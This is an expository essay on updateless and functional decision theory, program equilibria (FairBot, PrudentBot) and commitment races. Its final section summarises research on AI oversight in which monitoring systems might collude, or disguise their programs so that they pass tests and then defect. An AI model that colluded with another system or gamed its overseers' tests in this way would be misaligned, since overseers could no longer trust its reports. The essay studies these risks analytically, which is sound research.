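Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm is a program S that takes an input X, containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S at some points. Other parts of the world may contain a copy of S, or a different program that always gives the same output. Choosing S's output therefore determines the output in all of those places.

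The formulas are clearest in McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the world programs that the agent thinks might be real, and let E be a list with one possible execution history for each. U(E) is the utility of those histories. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y that maximises

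EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every E. The rescue needs only one world program:

```
if Predict(S, "in town") == "pay":
    if S("in town") == "pay":  payoff = 900
    else:                      payoff = 1000
else:
    payoff = 0
```

Suppose Predict is always right. If S returns "pay" on the input "in town", the program ends with 900. If S returns "refuse", the program ends with 0. Whichever output S returns, M assigns zero probability to the history that ends with 1,000, so the agent pays.

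Dai's theory came to be called updateless because the agent never uses its arrival in town to rule out the history in which the driver left it behind. An updateless agent can still learn, because its output may depend on its input. In Dai's example, the agent sees balls drawn one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and it must state the probability that the next ball is red. Among functions from past draws to answers, the one with the best average score gives the share of red balls remaining. After one red ball is drawn, the answer is 4/9, as it would be with ordinary updating.

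Dai's first version picks an output for one input at a time, which can lead an agent to settle for less than it could get. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a coin toss after which the agent chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If the agent sees heads and believes it would have taken $10 on tails, it does best to take $10. The same reasoning on tails also leads it to take $10.

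Dai corrected this in a version called UDT1.1, which evaluates whole policies. A policy f assigns an output to every input, and the agent finds the f that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

The agent then returns f(X). In the coin example, taking $20 on both sides is worth 20, taking $10 on both is worth 10, and taking different amounts on the two sides is worth nothing, so the agent always takes $20. McAllister points out that the calculation does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the best policy never has to repeat it. The search can be enormous, since two possible outputs and 40 possible inputs give more than a trillion policies.

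### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the structure of causal decision theory but change what the agent imagines varying. Instead of its physical act, it varies the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model for what its own procedure returns on these inputs. The graph G must now show logical dependence as well as causation. If the driver has modelled the agent's procedure accurately, his prediction depends on this variable, so the prediction changes when the agent supposes a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other.

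With a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 900 = 891, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The agent would still pay with a much less accurate driver, as long as the accuracy was above 10/19 (about 53 per cent), where the two policies have equal expected value. Below that accuracy it would refuse, because the rule attaches no value to honesty itself.

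The formula above considers one input at a time, as Dai's first version does. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, though the difference does not matter in their examples.

### Seeing the money first

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a stricter test, because the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, expected the agent to take only that box on seeing both full. Otherwise the second box is empty. If the agent sees $1,000,000 in the second box, should it leave the $1,000 behind?

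When both boxes are full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so an agent following causal decision theory takes both. An agent following functional decision theory also counts the possibility that the predictor would have shown it an empty box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, if the agent's procedure returns "one box" on seeing both boxes full, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, and the agent finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. If the procedure returns "both boxes", the agent gets $1,001,000 only when the predictor errs, and $1,000 otherwise.

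| Choice on seeing both boxes full | Value under causal decision theory | Value under functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Updateless decision theory gives the same values as functional decision theory because it also gives weight to the possibility of an empty box, which the agent does not observe. With these payoffs, leaving the thousand is the better policy if the predictor is right at least slightly more than half the time.

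The problem has the same structure as the rescue. Seeing the full box corresponds to arriving in town, and leaving the thousand to paying the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the framing is responsible, because the rescue story draws attention to dying in the desert while the box story draws attention to the money on the table. Refusing to pay the driver would also betray someone who saved the agent's life, which a purely decision-theoretic argument should set aside.

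Another argument for choosing policies is that an agent that does so has no reason to pay to avoid information, since it can always choose a policy that ignores what it sees. An evidential decision theorist that could not see into the second box would take only that box and expect $990,000. If it can see inside, it takes both boxes and expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold.

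The functional agent still leaves the thousand behind when it is sure that it will take one box, and therefore sure that the million is there. To consider taking both boxes, it has to suppose that its procedure returns a different output, and the predictor's forecast changes with that output. Its certainty about the million therefore makes no difference to the comparison.

### Commitments that the agent never made

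A resolute agent can follow through on a plan only if it has had a chance to adopt one. Suppose the stranded agent is unconscious when the driver finds it, and he reads its program before deciding whether to load it into the car. The agent's first choice would come when it woke up in town. With no earlier plan to keep to, a resolute agent would choose the best plan from then on, which is to refuse to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves it behind. A policy-choosing agent would pay, even though it had promised nothing and didn't know about the deal until after the ride. Under Piper's extension of resolute choice, the agent asks what it would have resolved to do had it considered the matter, so it would also pay.

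*Timeline of decision theory* credits counterfactual mugging to Vladimir Nesov, who introduced it in March 2009, and Dai used it as his first example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. Giving leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the higher average, so it hands over its $100 when it sees heads, even though it knows it will get nothing back.

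Gauthier's revised test would let the agent keep its money after heads, because the agent would have nothing if it had committed to give and $100 if it had not. The policy-choosing agent is more dependable, both here and in the case of the farmer whose unconditional assurance is worth 6.4 on average. It gives the assurance and keeps its word, even though one time in five this leaves it with a payoff of 0.

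The rules also treat threats like promises, which Gauthier refused to do. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses L from a theft and a further c if she retaliates. Bob steals with probability a from people he expects to retaliate, and with probability b from everyone else. Retaliation is the better policy if a(L + c) < bL. With L = 100, c = 200, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, Alice's expected loss is 30 if her policy is to retaliate and 50 if it isn't, so an updateless Alice retaliates whenever Bob steals. The same reasoning protects an agent from other people's threats, but it also gives each side a reason to be the one that will not yield, which can lead to a race to commit first.

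Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore refuses, even after it receives the blackmail letter, and loses the $1,000,000. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

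However, an agent that ignores its observations can still abandon a plan when its tastes change. Tomorrow Strotz's agent will value the early reward at 6 and the later one at 5. If it then chooses the best policy by tomorrow's preferences, it will take the early reward, just as a re-optimising agent would. It waits only if its designer has fixed one utility function for the whole period. These rules resolve conflicts between what an agent wants to do before and after it observes something, but not conflicts between different utility functions.

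### Binding in hindsight and rewriting in advance

Meacham (2010) proposes a related theory, cohesive decision theory. Roughly, the agent should act on the plan it would have bound itself to at the outset, whether or not it had any way of binding itself. In the desert it would have bound itself to pay, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham among the writers whose ideas resemble theirs. The agent still considers the familiar question of which binding would have been worth having, so Meacham's theory seems a smaller departure from standard theory than reasoning about the outputs of a mathematical function.

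A causal decision theorist that can rewrite its own program stays closer still to standard theory. Suppose the driver scans the agent at noon, predicts its behaviour from the scan and arrives at midnight. If the agent can rewrite itself at eleven in the morning, the driver will scan the new program. Rewriting itself to pay is then worth 900 and leaving itself unchanged is worth 0, so it rewrites itself. If its first chance to do so comes at one in the afternoon, it can no longer change the scan. Let p be the chance that the driver has predicted that it will pay. The agent expects 900p if it rewrites itself to pay and 1,000p if it doesn't, so it leaves itself unchanged and spends the night in the desert.

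LessWrong describes the same divide in counterfactual mugging. Before the predictor copies it, a causal agent will commit to giving the money. After the copying but before the coin toss, it will decline to commit, although its payoffs and its uncertainty about the coin have not changed.

The table shows the outcome in the rescue for an agent that is awake before the driver reads its program and for one that is unconscious until it reaches town.

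| Agent | Awake beforehand | Unconscious until town |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, cannot rewrite itself | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, can rewrite itself | 900 | 0 |
| Resolute | 900 | 0 |
| Policy-choosing | 900 | 900 |

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize causal decision theory because an agent following it would want to stop following it for all future problems. They report that some of its defenders, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time can be rational. The dispute makes less practical difference to a designer than it suggests. A designer who reasons causally, and who finishes the program before any driver inspects it, has good reason to build an agent that pays. The designer's program would act differently from a policy-choosing agent only when someone had already made the prediction, for example from an earlier version of the program.

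A causal agent can also have reason to pay without rewriting anything. If the driver predicts by running a detailed simulation, an agent that seems to be in town may be the simulated copy, and paying would then cause the driver to pick up the original. If the agent gives this possibility probability s and cares about the original's payoff, paying gains about 900s and costs 100(1 − s), so it pays when s is above one in ten. According to LessWrong, such reasoning can lead causal agents to act as updateless ones do. It doesn't help if the driver judges by reading the agent's code without running it.

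### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows the state of the world and what each act will yield should take the act that yields most. The stranded agent meets these conditions once it is in town.

He supports it with a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she told the agent that she had predicted it would take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices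 again. Under functional decision theory, the agent still takes the left box.

The calculation is the same as in the rescue. A policy of taking the left box kills the agent with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking the right one costs $100 almost every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent regards burning to death as worse than losing $10²⁶. Defenders say the policy should be judged across all the situations the predictor might have created. Nearly every agent disposed to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill describes the one agent in a trillion trillion for whom the policy fails.

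That reply explains why one would build such an agent, but not why the agent should still follow its policy after reading the note. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self, which is a separate consideration from decision theory itself. This makes paying the driver easier to accept, but it is less clear what the agent with the bomb owes to a past self that had never heard of the predictor.

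An agent that always obeys the principle refuses to pay the driver and gets 0, so anyone who finds the bomb case decisive needs some other reason to pay. Gauthier's revised test provides one, at least for an agent that gave the driver a sincere assurance, because the agent is better off keeping that assurance than it would have been if it had never given one. The agent facing the bomb has made no earlier commitment, so it does what is best from now on and takes the right box. An agent that uses this test can therefore pay the driver and avoid the bomb, but it gives up the average gains from counterfactual mugging and from the farmer's risky assurance.

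### When do two processes compute the same function?

To apply these theories, an agent must know which parts of the world vary with its output. MacAskill argues that a predictor usually doesn't need anything like a copy of the agent. For example, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor could go by accent. Functional decision theory would treat this as a mere correlation, so the agent would take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

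In the rescue case, that result seems right to me in only one sense that matters for design. If a driver judges by accent, refusing later does not reduce the agent's chance of a lift.

 An agent that refused such a driver would gain 100 whenever he picked it up and lose nothing otherwise.

MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny change in the physical process that fills the box could switch the right answer from two boxes to one. This would happen at some point if the process were gradually made more like a mind that forecasts the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, which partly answers this objection. The values of the two options can then change gradually, and the choice switches sharply only where they cross, as it does when the driver's accuracy passes 10/19. How to measure the degree of dependence remains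 unexplained.

His deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the foreign minus sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it means "positive", and nothing in the machines themselves determines which it means.

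Dai's formulation partly answers this objection, because it requires only that one output determine the other, as with the two calculators, and not that the two match. But MacAskill expects the difficulty to return for any account of such dependence, since on most accounts of computation one physical process implements many programs at once. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's program, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

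The updateless agent's choice in the rescue case depends on how the program is written. Suppose the program's first line tests a constant that records whether the driver stopped, instead of calling Predict. The agent may be unsure of the constant's value, but the agent's output no longer affects that value, so the updateless agent refuses, as a causal agent would. Both programs describe the same events on the road, and the formula doesn't determine which one the agent should use. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies to MacAskill that taking one box must be right given that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. That is true, but MacAskill's complaint is that we lack a way to establish that dependence. The problem is least serious when the driver runs an exact copy of the agent's code, and most serious when the driver forms an impression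 of a large, opaque system.

### Schwarz's criticisms

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that their formula requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a function returns "pay" on a given input, it cannot also return "refuse" on that input. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption of this kind, so the agent could infer that refusing leads to 1,000, to 0, or to anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general account of how to reason from such assumptions, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproven conjectures, some of which must be false.

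Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that pays, since such agents could exist without any mathematical truth being different. This would be enough in the rescue, because the driver picks up agents of that kind and leaves the others.

Schwarz also finds the theory's advice absurd. He thinks that if a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her one dollar, and nobody will ever blackmail you again, you should pay. She would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses to pay, but he considers this irrelevant because being left alone is no longer an option. He admits that this argument will not persuade anyone who disagrees, and that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

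Schwarz's remarks on how to measure success are more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents get more utility. But if a causal agent and a functional agent face the same two full boxes, the causal agent leaves with $1,000 more. The functional agent does better only if we also count how often each agent sees a full box. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this, and says that it amounts to asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent for the best results over its lifetime. Even then, the answer depends on the environment, because someone might reward causal agents and punish functional ones.

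Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by restricting their claim to fair problems, in which outcomes depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. They have not managed to define fairness precisely. One of their examples is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

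Schwarz's Procreation example raises a further difficulty. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he values even a miserable existence highly. He believes that his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable. Suppose existence is worth 100 to him without children and 10 with them, and non-existence is worth 0. He has children if he puts the chance that his father's choice matched the theory's output above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A commenter objected that the story is impossible if father and son must always choose alike, but Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be only probable. The policy's benefits depend on a decision the father made before the son was born, so an engineer who wanted only the son's life to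 go well would not give him functional decision theory.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares functional decision theory with other decision theories by having them compete over many encounters in a simulation. Topper also reports that functional decision theory performs well on more classical problems in game theory, and argues that its potential for superiority is robust. How strongly such a simulation supports the theory depends on which agents meet and what they can tell about one another. Gauthier's formula similarly implies that constrained maximisers prosper in some populations and lose out in others.

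Schwarz would instead keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to giving in would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who could predict this would leave it alone. A stranded agent that disliked breaking its word by more than 100 would pay the driver, without having to reason about impossible outputs. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations of that kind practically never arise in a world like ours. The designer would have to decide how strong the dislike should be, and any fixed strength, like a fixed bonus for keeping resolutions, may be too small for the price the driver asks. A policy-choosing agent would accept any price below 1,000 from a driver who predicts perfectly, so its designer would not need to foresee the price.

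## Theorems on agents that can read each other's programs

So far the driver in the rescue has only made predictions, but game theory treats him as a second player with his own payoffs. Suppose the ride costs him 40 in fuel and time, and the payment is worth 100 to him. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the driver's second.

| | Driver stops | Driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's policy is to pay | 900, 60 | 0, 0 |
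| Agent's policy is to refuse | 1,000, −40 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can see what the other has chosen, the agent never does worse by refusing to pay, so the driver drives on. Economists call a player who commits first and visibly a Stackelberg leader. If the agent leads by committing to pay, the driver's best reply is to stop, and the agent gets 900. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that real players often gain by committing to a fixed strategy before a game begins.

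A leader can sometimes do better still by committing to a lottery. If the agent pays with probability p, the driver expects 100p − 40 from stopping, which is positive when p exceeds 0.4. An agent that commits to paying 41 per cent of the time therefore gets the lift and expects 959. This works only if the driver can inspect the lottery itself, because he could learn little about the odds from a single payment or refusal.

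When each player is tempted to let the other down, however, a fixed commitment by one of them is useless, because the other takes advantage of it. They need conditional commitments, which hold if the other player is committed in a stated way. Such commitments can easily be circular. If one player commits to doing whatever the other does, and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. Computer programs that read each other make it possible to say exactly which conditional commitments work.

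### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes 1 for itself or gives 3 to the other. Each player gets 3 if both give and 1 if both take. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the taker gets 4. A player therefore gets 1 more by taking than by giving, whatever the other player does.

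In the program game built on this dilemma, the players submit programs that choose for them. Each program receives the other's source code, can also read its own, and then cooperates (gives) or defects (takes). If the programs are p₁ and p₂, player i gets uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where uᵢ is that player's payoff function in the original dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

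The simplest cooperative program compares texts:

```
if opponent_code == my_code:  cooperate
else:                         defect
```

Moshe Tennenholtz made this program well known in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Two copies of the program form an equilibrium because they cooperate and get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

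Trivial differences in the text prevent this cooperation. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program defects against a variant of itself that differs only by an added comment, an extra space, or the equivalent wording "if the codes differ, defect, else cooperate". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved variants, but would then have to decide which programs to trust before the game starts.

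Looser text checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

Still, exact copies are much more common among machines than among people, and two instances of one AI model may well meet. But the test does not help in the rescue, where the agent and the driver have different tasks and so cannot run the same program.

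### Cooperating by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that reasons about its opponent's behaviour instead of comparing program texts. It searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about both. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

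Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation is consistent with their code, but mutual defection seems to be as well. Slepnev's proof rules out defection using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose the axioms prove that *if* a statement X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove X itself.

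Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

1. By the programs' code, if B is provable then A is true, and if A is provable then B is true. The axioms can prove both of these facts.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So the axioms prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
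4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

This is a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 instead of 3. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch proved that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some large enough length. That search may still take impossibly long, and Barasz and colleagues claim only that their theorems show such cooperation is possible, without claiming that it is practical.

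FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, and so gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs an extra axiom, that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against that program requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so a proof that any search fails is also a proof that the axioms are consistent. The ordinary axioms cannot provide such a proof if they are consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

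PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and takes advantage of agents that always cooperate. Its designers defend this apparent ruthlessness with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus "cooperates" with you by not mutating into something worse, but you do not owe it the favour of infecting your friends.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write a program that cooperates with every program except X.

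### Cooperating by simulation

Instead of proving what an opponent will do, a program could run the opponent's code and see. The trouble is that two programs that both do this will run each other for ever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a small random element:

```
with probability ε:  cooperate
otherwise:           run the opponent against me and copy its action
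```

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating without simulating, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate, even if ε is tiny. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

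Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability c when it faces this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the opponent expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with c, so it does best to cooperate every time and get 3. If ε is above 2/3, the program cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent does better by defecting. The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game, which must be true in a program game because the opponent receives the same input in both.

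The method can be slow. With ε at 0.01, a chain takes 100 runs on average, and each run may itself take a lot of computation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) notes that the original program does not generally work with three or more players and reaches only a limited range of outcomes with two. The paper introduces improved programs that reach far more, but it also proves that simulation cannot sustain every outcome that text comparison can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

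Two designers who have never communicated might choose different methods, one proof and the other simulation. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program still cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, whether it cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. A proof that the simulator cooperates would therefore lead FairBot to cooperate, and the simulator would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, as before, it follows that such a proof exists. PrudentBot also takes part in this mutual cooperation if it accepts an opponent that defects against defectors with probability 1 − ε instead of certainty. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of these programs.

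In the rescue, a driver could use either method on his own, by running the agent's program on the input "in town" or by looking for a proof that the agent pays.

### The folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues conclude that for two players, the potential of conditional commitments is "essentially unlimited". They prove that the players can reach every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs in some equilibrium of the same commitment game. A pair is feasible if the players can produce it by some joint choice of actions, possibly using a shared lottery. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did everything possible to hold its payoff down. Kalai and colleagues add that the commitments are voluntary, because each player can always play the original game without one.

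Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. Tennenholtz had already proved one for program games. According to Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz's theorem covers players who randomise separately, while Kalai and colleagues allow them to coordinate how they randomise.

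The exact-copy program shows why such theorems hold. To sustain a chosen outcome, both players submit the same program, which plays its part in that outcome if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise does whatever hurts the other player most. Nobody gains by deviating, because a deviator gets no more than it could have secured alone.

This construction does not guarantee a good outcome. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player can secure 1 by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is a lottery in which both players cooperate one time in three and only the second player cooperates otherwise, which gives the first player about 3.67 and the second player 1. If the price of the rescue is not fixed, any price between 40 and 1,000 is possible, and so is leaving the agent in the desert.

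Worse outcomes become possible when players can hurt each other. Suppose each player can also attack, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 100. In the ordinary game nobody would attack. But two programs could cooperate *and* attack each other, leaving each player with 3 − 1 − 100 = −98. If each program punishes any deviation by defecting and attacking, a deviator gets at most 1 − 100 = −99, so neither player can gain by deviating.

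The theorem shows how agents could keep almost any agreement, but it doesn't determine which one they will make. Each player would like to choose the agreement by committing first.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a danger involving agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. It calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

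Suppose the stranded agent and the driver can bargain over the price. If neither has committed, they split the gain equally at a price of 520, and each gets 480. If only the agent has committed, to paying no more than 50, and the driver learns of it, he accepts because a profit of 10 is better than nothing. The agent then gets 950. If only the driver has committed, to charging 990, and the agent learns of it, the agent accepts for the same reason and gets 10, while the driver gets 950. If both have committed, there is no ride and each gets 0.

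An agent that looks first will yield to any commitment it finds, so looking weakens its position. Let x be the chance that the driver has already committed. The agent expects 950(1 − x) if it commits without looking, and 10x + 480(1 − x) if it looks first and makes no commitment of its own. Committing without looking is better whenever x is below 47/48, or about 98 per cent. The driver faces the same choice. If both commit with probability 47/48, neither can gain by changing, and about 96 per cent of encounters end with the agent still in the desert. Each player then expects about 20, although both could have had 480.

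Kokotajlo stresses that an agent commits "first" if it commits before it has learned, or worked out, what the other has committed to, even if it does so later in time. An agent that adopts an updateless policy in effect makes a great many commitments at once, so it has a reason to adopt the policy early, before it has thought hard about which commitments are wise.

Good intentions don't remove the problem. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about which demands are fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of energy, of which the second system can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50, while the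 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If each system uses the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that such disasters deserve attention because software can make lasting commitments more easily and more credibly than people can. He does not claim that they are the likely outcome. He also argues that intelligent agents will not avoid the danger by waiting, because they will weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of moving early, and that advantage will make them commit sooner than is good for them collectively.

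In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky argued that an agent facing an unfair demand need not always accept or always refuse. If he were dividing $10 with someone who demanded $6, and he considered $5 fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they did it. In the rescue, an agent that considers 480 each to be fair would accept the price of 990 just over half the time. A small disagreement about fairness would rarely prevent a deal. If the driver held out for a profit of 500, the agent would still accept about 96 per cent of the time.

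This improves on fixed demands, but it deters only people who set their demands by forecasting the response. A driver who committed to 990 before considering how agents might respond will still demand it. Another commenter argued that such drivers follow the same logic as the fair agent, since they too fear that compromise will reduce their bargaining power. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not resolve. Kokotajlo thought that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he was less confident that the first powerful AI systems would be rational in that sense.

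Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, make bargaining failures less harmful without changing the bargaining itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who delegate a game to representatives without knowing how those representatives will play. The people change the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the representatives would have played the original game.

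For example, the agent and the driver could agree that if their demands clash, the driver will drop the agent at a nearby well for a small fee. Say this is worth 100 to the agent and 15 to the driver. Both must keep bargaining as if a clash were still worth 0. With the 96 per cent clash rate above, the agent's expected payoff then rises from about 20 to 116, and the driver's from about 20 to 34. If they took the value of the well into account when bargaining, each would prefer a clash to the 10 it gets by yielding. Both would then always commit, and the driver would get 15, less than the 20 or so he expected before the agreement.

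So a safe Pareto improvement also requires a commitment, and each side must be able to check that the other is keeping it. The improvement does not determine who gets the better price. Some see this as an advantage, because people could adopt the safeguard now and leave the bargaining to more capable systems later.

### Seeing part of the other program

Program games assume that each agent has complete access to the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with less access. Its intended application is AI oversight, where one system may have the job of reporting another's misconduct. Mutual cooperation in the paper's prisoner's dilemma represents collusion between two such systems, so cooperation is the outcome to prevent.

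In this model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A "transparency map" determines which distribution it receives for each actual opponent. The distribution can range from identifying the opponent exactly to revealing nothing about it. Each program works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, its level of caution.

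They proved that partial information about programs is useless if each player can replace its program with one that takes any action the player chooses but looks the same to the other player. The pure equilibria then lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without programs. In the rescue, if the agent could swap its paying program for a refusing one that looked the same to the driver, he would not stop in any equilibrium. Testing the agent may not help, because an agent that can recognise the driver's test questions can answer them all correctly and still refuse to pay in town.

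Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every logical step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the proofs are no less reliable, since Lean checks them all. Readers still have to check that the human-designed definitions express what the paper claims.

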